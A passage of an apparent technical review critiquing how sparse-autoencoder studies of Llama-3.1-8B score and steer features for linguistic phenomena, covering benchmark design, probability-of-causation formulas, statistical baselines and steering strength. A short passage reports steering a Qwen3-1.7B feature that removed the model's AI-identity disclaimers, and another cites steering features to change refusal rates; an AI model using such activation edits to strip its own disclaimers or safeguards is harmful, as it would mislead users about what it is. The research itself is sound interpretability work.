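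The researchers also tested the labels on people. Twenty American English speakers each judged five pairs from every one of the 67 types, for 6,700 judgments in total, and the majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs. Two other types failed this test and were left out of the benchmark. The paper sorts the 67 types into 12 groups, while Hardy and Padó count 13, apparently because they treat restrictions on which kinds of noun a verb accepts as a separate group.

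Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* that all the sentences from one template have essentially the same structure. In four of the six types that test subject-verb agreement, the verb comes right after its subject, so a model could pass by knowing only which two words tend to occur together. In the other two, the subject is always the first noun, so a model could pass by making the verb agree with the first noun. They also object to implausible sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues had argued that these do no harm because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that implausibility could still interact with the grammatical contrast, and cite evidence that it can affect people's judgments even when they choose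 between two sentences.

Another weakness of BLiMP is its repetitive vocabulary, in which the 20 most frequent nouns, verbs and adjectives make up 14.3% of all uses of such words. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt all 67 types in three versions, with common, rare and very rare words, and brought that share below 5%. The rarest version has pairs such as "The jockeys antagonize this/these reformist". Overall, models chose the right sentence almost as often with very rare words as with common ones, but they did clearly worse with very rare words where the contrast depended on facts about a particular word, such as whether a verb takes an object.

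### What a stronger set would contain

For a phenomenon like simile, the most valuable addition would be the two rows missing from the table above: literal uses of "like" as controls and similes without "like" as positives. If an edit leaves an error, the set would also need a grammatical control and an ungrammatical sentence that keeps the phenomenon. Ma and colleagues' paraphrases suggest also testing a polite request that has been completely reworded but is still polite. Including rare words, as White and Arase's benchmark does, would show whether a feature for plurals still activates on "reformists".

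Some sentences should be kept out of the search for features and used only for testing. Hardy and Padó held out a fifth of BLiMP. With 50 pairs, the same split leaves only ten for testing, which is one practical reason to build larger sets.

It would also help to run the search on a phenomenon that doesn't exist. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) studied whether probes for sentence structure predict how well models do on BLiMP. For comparison, they trained a probe unrelated to syntax, on how similar two words are in a fixed table of word meanings. Across models, this probe's accuracy was highly correlated with scores on irregular verb forms. The LinguaLens search has no such baseline, and it passes on its ten best candidates whether or not any feature represents the phenomenon. Running it on fifty pairs of unrelated sentences, with the positive in each pair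 chosen at random, would show how high the best of 262,144 features can score by chance.

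## Representation confidence: does a feature track the phenomenon?

Jing and colleagues rank features by Feature Representation Confidence (FRC), a score that combines two probabilities. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the phenomenon switches a feature on. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that removing it switches the feature off. SAELing and LinguaLens both use these names but calculate the probabilities differently, so a feature that scores 0 in one can score 0.5 in the other.

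### Two ways to calculate it

SAELing compares two rates. Let p1 be the share of sentences with the phenomenon on which the feature is active, and p0 the share of control sentences on which it is active. Then

PN = (p1 − p0) / p1

PS = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

Suppose a feature is active on 90% of past-tense sentences and 30% of controls. A third of its activity on the past-tense sentences would presumably have happened anyway, so PN is 0.67. The feature is off on 70% of controls, and adding the past tense raises its activation rate by 60 of those 70 points, so PS is 0.86.

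LinguaLens counts pairs instead. One pair for the linking verb "be" is "My grandmother was a nurse" and "My grandmother worked as a nurse". There are four possible outcomes for each feature:

| Outcome | Sentence with the phenomenon | Control sentence | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched | on | off | s |
| Both | on | on | b |
| Neither | off | off | n |
| Reversed | off | on | r |

PS is the share of pairs with an inactive control in which the feature is on when the phenomenon is present. PN is the share of pairs with an active positive in which the feature is off when the phenomenon is absent:

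PS = s / (s + n)

PN = s / (s + b)

In both versions, FRC is the harmonic mean of the two:

FRC = 2 × PS × PN / (PS + PN)

A harmonic mean stays low if either number is low. For example, a feature that switches on in 5 of 50 pairs and is off everywhere else has a PN of 1 and a PS of 0.1. The ordinary average would be 0.55, but the FRC is 0.18.

Substituting the formulas for PS and PN simplifies both scores:

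SAELing: FRC = 2(p1 − p0) / (1 + p1 − p0)

LinguaLens: FRC = 2s / (2s + b + n)

The SAELing score depends only on the gap between a feature's activation rates on the positives and the controls. A feature that is active on 60% of the positives and none of the controls gets 0.75, and so does one that is active on all the positives and 40% of the controls. PS and PN are worth reading separately because the score doesn't distinguish a feature that often misses the phenomenon from one that is often active without it.

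The LinguaLens score doesn't contain r, so a reversed pair never counts against a feature.

### Pearl's probabilities of causation

Judea Pearl defined PN and PS in 1999 to measure how likely it is that one event caused another. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) introduces them with the example of aspirin and headaches. If someone took an aspirin and their headache went away, PN is the probability that the headache would have stayed without the aspirin. If someone took nothing and still has a headache, PS is the probability that an aspirin would have ended it. In the feature version, the phenomenon corresponds to the aspirin and an active feature corresponds to relief.

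Nobody can observe the same headache both with and without an aspirin, so Tian and Pearl worked out when group rates are enough to calculate PN and PS. They proved that two assumptions suffice. Exogeneity, or no confounding, means that nothing else that affects the outcome differs systematically between the groups. Monotonicity means that the cause never prevents the effect. Under both assumptions, the SAELing formulas give PN and PS exactly. The PN formula was already familiar in epidemiology and in court. It exceeds one half when exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease, and courts have often used that doubling as a test of legal responsibility.

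Without monotonicity, the formulas give only lower bounds on PN and PS. Tian and Pearl show that the upper bound on PN is then min(p1, 1 − p0)/p1, which is often 1.

For SAE features, monotonicity would mean that adding the phenomenon never switches a feature off, so there are no reversed pairs. This is unlikely to hold for every feature. The control sentence about the grandmother contains "worked as" and the original doesn't, so a feature for "as" would be on only in the control. TopK, the sparsity rule in these SAEs, can also produce reversed pairs. It keeps only the 128 highest-scoring features, so an edit that raises other features' scores can push a feature out of the top 128.

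A language model can process both sentences of a pair, so LinguaLens can directly count the pairs in which the feature's activation switches, without assuming monotonicity. This makes its formulas closer than SAELing's to Pearl's definitions. They still assume that the control is the same sentence without the phenomenon, which is only approximately true. Pearl's definitions also measure how often a cause produces an effect, and were not meant to penalise a cause that sometimes prevents it. A score for how well a feature tracks a phenomenon should penalise features that the phenomenon sometimes turns off.

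### One feature on 80 pairs

Suppose a feature is active on 74 of 80 sentences with the phenomenon and on 6 of their 80 controls. The rates are 0.925 and 0.075, and the SAELing formulas give

PN = 0.85 / 0.925 = 0.92

PS = 0.85 / (1 − 0.075) = 0.92

FRC is therefore also 0.92. To use the LinguaLens formulas, we need to know which pairs the six active controls belong to. If monotonicity holds, the feature is also active on the other sentence of each of those pairs. That gives 68 switched pairs, 6 pairs where the feature is active on both sentences, and 6 where it is active on neither. PS and PN are both 68/74, or 0.92, so the two versions agree.

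Now suppose the six active controls belong to the six pairs in which the feature missed the phenomenon. There are then 74 switched pairs and 6 reversed pairs, in which the feature is active only on the control. PS and PN are both 74/74, so FRC is 1. FRC has risen from a good score to a perfect one, even though the rates haven't changed and six pairs are now reversed.

In the extreme case, a feature switches on with the phenomenon in 10 of 50 pairs and is reversed in the other 40. It detects the absence of the phenomenon much better than its presence, yet its LinguaLens score is also 1. The filter LinguaLens applies before ranking wouldn't remove it, because the filter ignores the sign of the difference. GPT-4o probably would reject it, and such features must be rare. Features with a few reversed pairs are probably much more common, and they are harder to spot.

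### What a random feature scores

A feature that is active on half of all sentences at random scores 0 in SAELing, apart from sampling noise, because p1 equals p0. In LinguaLens, each of the four outcomes happens in about a quarter of the pairs, so PS, PN and FRC are all 0.5.

A random feature that is active on a share q of sentences has a PS of q, a PN of 1 − q, and an FRC of 2q(1 − q). Its FRC is 0.18 if it is active on 10% or 90% of sentences, and reaches a maximum of 0.5 if it is active on half of them.

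Most unrelated features would score below the floor of 0.5, because the two sentences of a pair share most of their words. If a feature's state differs between the sentences in only a tenth of the pairs, half of them in each direction, its FRC is 0.1. The floor is most relevant when the edit changes much of the sentence, but it is still a sensible baseline for the published scores.

### The published averages

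Jing and colleagues averaged the scores over several layers for each level of language:

| Level | English PS | English PN | English FRC | Chinese FRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Syntax | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Semantics | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Pragmatics | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

All eight FRC averages are above 0.5, though Chinese morphology is not far above it. If no pairs are reversed, an FRC of 0.75 means that the feature switches on with the phenomenon in 30 of 50 pairs, and 0.82 means 35 of 50. The Chinese morphology score corresponds to only 24 of 50. These are real associations, but even in English a typical selected feature doesn't respond to the edit in about a third of the pairs.

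PN is higher than PS at every level in both languages, so the features more often miss the phenomenon than respond to a sentence without it. For English syntax, the averages correspond to roughly 35 switched pairs, 9 or 10 in which the feature is off in both sentences, and 5 in which it is on in both. One would expect this pattern if several features each covered some of a phenomenon's examples.

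The averages describe only the best features. Jing and colleagues included only features that GPT-4o had accepted, and where it accepted more than three, they averaged the three with the highest FRC. They report no spread, so the difference between 0.78 for semantics and 0.79 for pragmatics probably means nothing.

The gap between English and Chinese morphology is larger, but it could come from the sentences as well as from the language model being tested. Jing and colleagues expanded their handwritten examples into full sets using DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, for Chinese and an OpenAI model for English. Less precise Chinese edits would lower the Chinese scores even if the tested model handled both languages equally well.

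### When a feature counts as on

Both versions of FRC need a rule for when a feature is on, and the scores depend on it. LinguaLens counts a feature as on in a sentence if its activation is at or above its median over the full corpus. This works badly for sparse features. If a feature is inactive on more than half the corpus, its median is zero. SAE activations are never negative, so the feature counts as on in every sentence, even those where its activation is zero. No pair is switched, PN is 0, and PS is zero divided by zero.

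Almost every SAE feature is sparse. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that about 89% of the 24,576 features in a GPT-2 SAE were active between 1% and 10% of the time. The SAEs in LinguaLens are much sparser. They have 128 of 262,144 features active per token, so the average feature can be active in at most about one in 200 ten-token sentences.

The published formula therefore can't have produced the published scores. The code most likely uses another rule, perhaps counting a feature as on only when its activation is strictly above the median. For a sparse feature, any activation above zero would then count, however weak. The selected features for English morphology have an average maximum activation of 0.03 at layer 0 and 1.89 at layer 30, and FRC treats the two alike.

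The median does work as a threshold for features that are active on most text, but it counts such a feature as on in about half of the corpus, which is the rate at which a random feature gets its highest score.

SAELing's cutoff for PN, a fifth of the feature's maximum activation, can also change the score a lot. If the feature that is active on 74 of 80 positives also responded strongly to 6 controls and weakly to 24 more, counting every activation would give a PN of 0.59, a PS of 0.88 and an FRC of 0.71. If the cutoff excluded the 24 weak activations from PN, it would rise to 0.92 and FRC to 0.90.

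The cutoff also depends on the single sentence with the highest activation. For the simile feature, a maximum of 3.288 puts the cutoff at 0.66. One new sentence with an activation of 6 would raise the cutoff to 1.2, which could improve the feature's score even though its response to all the other sentences stayed the same.

A simple remedy would be to report the score at several thresholds, since a feature that does well at only one deserves less trust. Another is to drop the threshold and count how often the activation is higher on the sentence with the phenomenon than on its control.

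### Scoring features on the sentences that selected them

LinguaLens selects features by their FRC on 50 pairs and then reports their FRC on the same 50 pairs. A feature usually ranks near the top partly because it tracks the phenomenon well and partly because it happens to suit these particular sentences, so the reported scores are probably too high.

With only 50 pairs, a feature's score can differ a lot from its true score by chance. If a feature switches on in 30 of them, the 95% interval for its true rate is about 23 to 36 pairs in 50, which corresponds to an FRC between 0.63 and 0.84, assuming no reversed pairs. If many features had a true score of 0.75, the search would tend to pick those that happened to score above 0.80 on these pairs.

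Scoring features on held-out sentences would remove this inflation, and *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adopts the separation of selection and scoring data as a rule. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) used 7,063 prompts to select features and a separate 1,755 to measure their effects. With only ten held-out pairs, any one feature's score would be very imprecise, but the average over dozens of phenomena would show how much of a figure like 0.82 came from selection.

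Researchers could get a baseline on the real sentences, as well as on unrelated ones, by randomly choosing which sentence in each pair to label as the positive. In this permutation test, they score every feature on the randomly labeled pairs, record the highest score, and repeat this, say, 1,000 times. If a feature's real score exceeds the highest random-label score in at least 950 rounds, it is unlikely to be due to luck, even with 262,144 features to choose from.

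The LinguaLens version of FRC would do badly on this test. A feature that switches on in all 50 pairs would still score 1 after scrambling, because scrambling would reverse about half of its pairs and reversed pairs drop out of the formula. A feature with 30 switched pairs and 20 unchanged ones would fall only from 0.75 to about 0.60. The same feature's SAELing score would fall from 0.75 to about 0, so the test should use the gap between the rates.

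By that measure, the LinguaLens features would probably do well. If a feature has no connection to the phenomenon, each change within a pair is equally likely to go either way, so the probability that 30 changes all go the right way is about one in a billion. Even if all 262,144 features changed in 30 pairs, the probability that any of them would change the right way every time by luck is about 1 in 4,000. Twenty-three changes, all in the right direction, would be enough to keep that probability below 5%.

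Reversed pairs quickly weaken the evidence. With 30 switched pairs, 10 reversed and 10 unchanged, the FRC is 0.86, higher than any of the English averages. A feature that changed at random in 40 pairs would do at least as well about once in 900 tries, so chance results this good would be common in a search of this size. Whether a high FRC is strong evidence therefore depends on the number of reversed pairs, which LinguaLens does not report.

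Researchers working on other SAEs have used such controls. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched features between separately trained SAEs and tested the matches on new images. Of the 512 matched pairs in each of three settings, 54, 230 and 356 passed. When the researchers shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so chance explains almost none of the successes.

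Correcting for the number of features tested takes less work. *The Confidence Manifold* divides the usual significance threshold by the number of features, and 307 of the 24,576 features still correlated with a label for correctness. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) gave each of 512 very active features in a small model an artificial copy, with similar correlations to the other features but no connection to the labels, which marked film reviews as positive or negative. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, 129 features did sufficiently better than their copies. Enkhbayar concludes that the remaining three quarters are noise or spurious correlation. This seems too strong, because the method fits all the features together and favours solutions that use few of them, so a real feature can fail when another one carries the same information.

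Neither correction helps if the method would find similar features in a network that had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes checking for this by applying the same analysis to a copy of the network with random weights. When the researchers did this for probes, some apparent discoveries disappeared and the measured effects became much smaller.

### What a high score establishes

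If a feature has a high FRC, few reversed pairs and a similar score on new sentences, then removing the phenomenon from a sentence reliably switches the feature off. This is better evidence than a correlation in ordinary text because the researchers made the change themselves. It shows that changing the input causes the feature to change, but only for edits like those in the set, and the feature may be responding to a cue word that comes with the phenomenon.

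Jing and colleagues also treat a high PN as a sign that unrelated input doesn't activate a feature. PN doesn't measure this, because it covers only edited versions of the same sentences. A past-tense feature that also responds to recipes could still have a PN of 1 if none of the controls mentioned food. Their separate check against other constructions is the relevant evidence, and their published results cover three phenomena: the past tense, contrast between clauses, and verbs without an object.

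FRC doesn't measure the model's output, so a feature could have a perfect score and no effect on what the model writes. Guo and colleagues show why even output data would not be enough. Ordinary prompts vary a model's activations in some directions and leave them constant in others. Two models could therefore behave identically on a dataset, and have the same association scores, but respond differently when a researcher moves their activations in a direction that those prompts don't vary.

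The strength of a feature's association and the effect of removing it often conflict. In one example chosen for illustration, Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting the feature with the strongest association to zero barely changed that probability, but setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised it to 0.403.

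Across four combinations of model and SAE, Guo and colleagues used a linear fit between activation and output to predict the effect of setting single features to zero. Where there was an effect, the fit predicted its direction correctly in 17% to 35% of cases. A prediction from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations, was correct in 91% to 97%. The linear fit's errors depend partly on which tokens it uses. If it uses only the last token, it predicts no effect for a feature that is active only on earlier ones.

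## Intervention confidence: does changing a feature change the output?

Jing and colleagues tested whether features affect what the model writes by changing the values of single features while Llama-3.1-8B was generating text. They combined the results in a second score, Feature Intervention Confidence (FIC).

### Editing a feature and judging the text

Ablation sets a feature to 0, and enhancement sets it to 10. The decoder then rebuilds the activation with the edited value, and the model's remaining layers process the result. Jing and colleagues compared the resulting text with the text the model generates with the SAE in place but no edit. The SAE's reconstruction error affects both texts, so it can't explain a difference between them.

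People could not easily see the effect of changing one feature in one layer, which suggests that the effects are small. Jing and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o compare the output after each intervention with the default output, both cut to 100 tokens. They gave it a definition of prominence for each phenomenon, which for similes covers how often they occur, how rich their imagery is and how much they add to clarity. An enhancement succeeds if GPT-4o finds the phenomenon more prominent after the intervention, and an ablation succeeds if it finds it less prominent. GPT-4o's agreement with the three linguists was measured on a different task, deciding whether a feature tracks a phenomenon, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4o compares texts.

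As a random control, they made the same edits to randomly chosen features of the same layer. Let T be the success rate for the targeted feature and C the rate for the control:

enhancement effect = (T − C) / (1 − C)

ablation effect = (T − C) / T

FIC is the harmonic mean of the two effects:

FIC = 2 × enhancement effect × ablation effect / (enhancement effect + ablation effect)

The two effects have the same form as PS and PN in SAELing. The first is the share of the control's failures that the targeted feature turns into successes, and the second is the share of the targeted feature's successes that the control would not have produced.

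The ablation effect can reach 1 only if the control never succeeds. For the past tense, the control succeeds 44% of the time, so the largest possible ablation effect is 0.56. A feature that succeeded every time in both tests would have an FIC of only 0.72.

### The published results

The table gives the success rates and FIC in percent. The two effects are calculated from the rates.

| Phenomenon | Layer | Enhancement, targeted / control | Ablation, targeted / control | Enhancement effect | Ablation effect | Published FIC |
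|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 8 | 12 / 4 | 48 / 44 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Linking verb | 18 | 52 / 24 | 48 / 40 | 36.8 | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| Causality | 22 | 32 / 20 | 40 / 36 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Simile | 26 | 72 / 52 | 48 / 52 | 41.7 | −8.3 | 6.9 |
| Politeness | 31 | 60 / 32 | 44 / 20 | 41.2 | 54.5 | 46.9 |

For causality, the enhancement effect is 0.12 / 0.80 = 0.15 and the ablation effect is 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10, so FIC is 2 × 0.15 × 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.12, as published. The published past-tense, linking-verb and politeness scores also match the formula, but the simile score doesn't. The formula, including its rule for negative effects, gives 7.6.

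LinguaLens mentions six features, but its table lists five. It also describes the results as averages over three features per phenomenon, although the figures are identical to those in SAELing, which tested one feature per phenomenon. The table therefore almost certainly shows results for five individual features.

A feature can have a high representation score (FRC) but a much lower intervention score (FIC). In SAELing, the simile feature has an FRC of 0.92 but an FIC of 0.07, and the politeness feature has an FRC of 0.98 but an FIC of 0.47. The two scores cannot be compared for causality because Jing and colleagues report the FRC of one feature but intervened on another.

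### How much of this could be chance

Jing and colleagues conclude that every feature they tested has clear causal effects. They report 50 comparisons per feature. With 50 outputs per rate, the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, so a 4-point advantage could easily be noise. Only four of the ten differences are more than twice their standard error: those from enhancing linking verbs, similes and politeness, and from ablating politeness.

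The rates may have been based on 25 outputs rather than 50. With 50 outputs, rates move in steps of 2 points, so about half of them should not be multiples of 4. But all 20 published rates are multiples of 4, which would happen by chance in about one in a million such tables. With 25 outputs, every rate is a multiple of 4. The standard error would then be up to 14 points, and only the enhancements of linking verbs and politeness would pass the test, both narrowly.

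Averaged over the five features, targeted enhancement succeeded 19 points more often than the control, with a standard error of about 4 points, or 5.5 if there were 25 outputs per rate. That is good evidence that enhancing these features has an effect beyond that of enhancing a random feature, at least in GPT-4o's judgment. Targeted ablation succeeded only 7 points more often, with a standard error of 4 to 6 points, so the table doesn't establish that ablation works in general.

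Politeness has an unusually large effect because its control rate is 20%, while the other controls range from 36% to 52%. Its targeted ablation rate of 44% is lower than the 48% for the past tense, linking verbs and similes.

Ablating a random feature usually changes nothing. Only 128 of about 262,000 features are active on each token, so at most 12,800 can be active somewhere in a 100-token text. If each control run sets one random feature to 0, that feature was already at 0 throughout at least 95% of the texts. The default and ablated texts then differ only through random sampling, so GPT-4o should prefer each about half the time. The 20% rate is well below half. Perhaps GPT-4o often rated the two texts equally polite and ties counted as failures, or it favored one position in the prompt. Running several hundred more controls would take little compute and would show whether the 20% is stable.

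### How the penalty rule can reward a failed ablation

When an effect is negative, FIC uses half of its absolute value. Jing and colleagues introduced this rule so that a feature with a strong enhancement effect and a slightly negative ablation effect would not score zero. But the rule makes FIC rise as the negative effect becomes more negative.

Suppose ablating the simile feature had made similes less prominent in only 24% of outputs instead of 48%, with the control still at 52%. The ablation effect would be (0.24 − 0.52) / 0.24 = −1.17, which the rule would convert to +0.58. FIC would then be 48.6, the highest score in the table, even though ablating the feature reduced similes less than half as often as a random edit did. If ablation had matched the control exactly, FIC would be 0.

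The rule affected only one of the five features, simile. For larger sets of features, it would be better to report the two effects separately. A reader who sees 41.7 and −8.3 can tell that enhancement seemed to work and ablation did not, but a combined score of 6.9 could also come from two weak positive effects.

### Setting every feature to 10

The features LinguaLens selected for English morphology at layer 8 have an average maximum activation of 0.35. The past-tense feature is at this layer, so a value of 10 is probably almost 30 times its usual maximum. At layer 30, the average for English pragmatics is 2.03, so 10 is only about 5 times as high. The edit presumably also applies to every token, whereas a past-tense feature would normally be active only around verbs.

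The random controls suggest that the intervention itself disrupts the text. At layer 8, setting a random feature to 10 increased the prominence of the past tense in only 4% of outputs, far below the 50% expected if the two texts were equally good. At layer 26, the control rate for similes was 52%. Jing and colleagues suggest that interventions lower the quality of the text and so influence GPT-4o's judgment, which fits these rates well.

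Their sample outputs show what the edits did:

| Phenomenon | Default | Enhanced | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "May I have your phone number?" | "Can I please have your email address?" | "OK, what is your name?" |
| Linking verb | "Sure, my ideal room has good ventilation and is spacious." | "The room should be large and well lit." | "I can provide you with a list of the ideal characteristics…" |
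| Past tense | "I'm not a story, I'm a bot." | "I was asked for the story", then fragments such as "They: told:" | "Well, I don't actually have one…" |
| Simile | "Love is the burning passion of a summer night." | "I feel like butterflies are in my stomach." | "The more you write, the more time and love you will have." |

The politeness and linking-verb examples turned out as one would hope. The enhanced past-tense text contains many past-tense verbs but is incoherent. GPT-4o's definition of prominence for the past tense includes accuracy and fit with the context as well as frequency, so it could reasonably judge such a text a failure. This may be why enhancement succeeded in only 12% of cases. Counting the past-tense verbs, and checking separately for incoherent text, would have been a more direct measure.

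The simile examples are less convincing. One prompt asked for a simile about love, but the default output is a metaphor. Jing and colleagues say the enhanced text about winter uses simile, but its figurative sentence, "It's an icy haze", is also a metaphor. They suggest that the feature also contributes to vividness, which fits these outputs better than simile does.

A single fixed strength suits some features better than others. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest strength at which each feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In Gemma 2 2B, 88 of 100 features at layer 20 reached that mark, at strengths from 2 to 10. These strengths are multiples of the decoder column added to the activation, so they are not on the same scale as the 10 in LinguaLens. Features whose decoder columns pointed in similar directions to many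 others needed less strength, probably because steering one also steers the others. The rank correlation between this similarity and the strength needed was about −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B but only about −0.2 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, so the SAE's weights are at best a rough guide to the right strength.

Strengthening a feature further can also change what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B that was most active where a model says that, as an AI, it has no feelings or experiences. Without any edit, the model wrote such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Moderately strengthening the feature replaced the disclaimers with a contemplative, philosophical voice, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers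 disappeared. Researchers who tested only one high strength could therefore have concluded that the feature suppresses disclaimers.

Guo and colleagues found something similar when they compared strong edits with their gradient predictions. The predicted direction was right for nearly all features at their maximum natural activation, but at five times that maximum, the actual effect of most features differed from the prediction by more than half. Their edits changed the probability of a known answer rather than the style of a text, but the result is a reason to be careful about inferring a feature's ordinary role from its effect at an extreme value. Testing each feature at several multiples of its own maximum, starting with the maximum itself, would be more informative.

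Broken-down text is also hard to detect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that the usual detectors, which look for loops and abnormal length, flagged no outputs in some conditions where word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level.

### Why ablation had so little effect

Jing and colleagues suggest that when they remove one feature, others that control the same phenomenon compensate. They tested this on the four simile features and the four politeness features at layer 26. They edited one to four of a phenomenon's features at once, in 200 enhancement runs and 200 ablation runs for each phenomenon. As a control, they edited the same number of random features.

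Ablating all four features hardly changed the gap between the targeted features and the control, though it should have widened the gap if the features had been compensating for one another. As more features were edited, enhancement succeeded less often and ablation more often, for both targeted and random features. Jing and colleagues attribute these trends to worsening text quality. That makes sense for enhancement, but the rise in the control's ablation rate is hard to explain, because setting four random features to 0 should leave most outputs unchanged.

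Compensation does happen elsewhere. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features of Qwen3-1.7B that responded to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. With any one of them suppressed, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. Suppressing all three at the same strength sometimes produced sentences with placeholders in place of content. To check whether the larger total edit was responsible, they also pushed the activations in random directions until the distortion was equally large. Placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 texts with the three features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. Their edit pushed the activations away from each feature's direction, which can do more than setting a feature to 0, so the result doesn't carry over directly to ablation. But it shows that testing features together can reveal effects that testing them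 one at a time misses.

Ablation may have had little effect on most phenomena in LinguaLens because the compensating features were outside the group of four, or because a later layer recomputed what ablation removed. A simpler possibility is that the ablated feature was often inactive, in which case ablation would not change the text. For example, "I'm not a story, I'm a bot" has no past-tense verb, so the past-tense feature was probably already off. Consistent with this, politeness is the only phenomenon with a large ablation effect, and its default output, "May I have your phone number?", is polite. Ablating the past-tense feature while the model continues a story already in the past tense could test this explanation.

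### Choosing features that change the output

LinguaLens chose its candidate features by how they responded to text the model read. Researchers have found that this is a poor way to choose features for steering, which means changing a model's output by editing its activations. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features separate scores for input and output. They multiplied each feature's decoder column by the weights that turn the model's last activation into scores for the next token, then listed the 20 tokens the feature would promote most if it acted directly on the output. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", strengthened the feature and measured how much more likely the listed tokens became.

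Few features did well on both scores. Across Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third mostly showed the reverse pattern. One feature at layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had almost no effect at moderate strength. At high strength, the model kept repeating "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 that promoted "hair" had an input score of 0, but strengthening it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

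The LinguaLens results loosely fit this pattern. The enhancement effect is smallest for the past-tense feature at layer 8 of 32 and largest for the features at layers 26 and 31. But there are only five features, and the value of 10 was also most extreme at the earliest layer.

Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. That figure compares their results with those the benchmark's creators had published. In their own runs on Gemma 2 9B, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, which are gains of 86% and 21%. Selection clearly helps, by less than the headline figure. (Whether SAEs then steer better than simpler methods is a separate dispute, in which *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can.)

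A list of 20 tokens can reasonably summarize a feature for hair, but not one for the past tense, which applies to thousands of verbs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, use a measure that needs no list. They strengthen a feature and record how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changes in either direction. Features that caused large changes steered better than those chosen by output score in all three models they tested. The improvement is about 30% when the steering scores are compared directly. The 52.52% reported in the abstract is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over unselected features.

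Wang and colleagues also asked whether SAEs with more interpretable features are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs and scored the interpretability of each by having a language model describe its features and predict when they would be active. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, which means that of two SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65% of the time. When they used only the features that their confidence measure selected for each SAE, the correlation fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. Because they compared whole SAEs, the result doesn't show that an individual feature with a clear meaning is a bad choice for steering, but it does mean that a clear meaning is little reason to expect that steering with the feature will change the output.

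The best comparison of detection and steering for single features comes from *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), which asked AI agents to find the SAE feature that best represents each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese or job postings. On separating texts about the concept from similar texts, the best agent scored 92.9 out of 100, close to the 98.9 scored by features that experts chose. On steering the model's output by changing the feature, the best agent scored 31.5, about half the experts' 57.8. Some of the experts' features came from a public collection of features for steering, which probably widened the gap in steering scores.

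This steering test's design would also suit linguistic phenomena. Tan and colleagues scaled their random control to change the activations by as much as the feature did. GPT-4o rated how strongly the concept appeared in the default, steered and control texts without knowing which was which, and flagged broken text separately. The researchers set the strength of each agent's feature on separate prompts and had the model always pick its most likely next token, so random word choice could not cause a difference.

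Choosing features by gradient takes less computation, since it needs only one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues tested whether gradients could identify which of a set of candidate features had the largest steering effect at its maximum natural activation. Gradients identified it in 16 of 28 cases, including all four on Llama-3.1-8B. The association test that had selected the candidates did so in 3 cases, and a linear fit in 1. The gradient method needs a single number to describe the output. For subject-verb agreement, this could be the difference between the scores of "is" and "are", but there is no obvious equivalent for simile.

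Features that point in similar directions to the best detector may also steer just as well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features with the highest association scores is not the best way to steer, and that adding their neighbours helps. LinguaLens keeps the ten features with the highest FRC, so it could miss such neighbours if they respond to only some of a phenomenon's examples.

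Choosing features by their effect doesn't remove the problem of cue words. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) notes that the usual ways of selecting and validating features generally don't distinguish abstract features from those tied to particular tokens. If a feature only made the model write "like" more often, some of the extra uses would be similes, and GPT-4o's definition of simile mentions "comparisons using like or as". The enhanced sentence "I feel like butterflies are in my stomach" contains "like" but is at best a borderline simile. Counting how often enhancement produces similes with "as", and how often it produces "like" without a comparison, would help to distinguish an abstract simile feature from one tied to the word "like".

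## Phonetics, phonology and morphology

In SAELing, Jing and colleagues found SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B for sibilants (hissing sounds such as the "s" in "sip" and the "sh" in "ship"), vowels, and stress (the extra prominence of one syllable in a word). The model has these features even though it has never received sound as input.

### Three perfect scores

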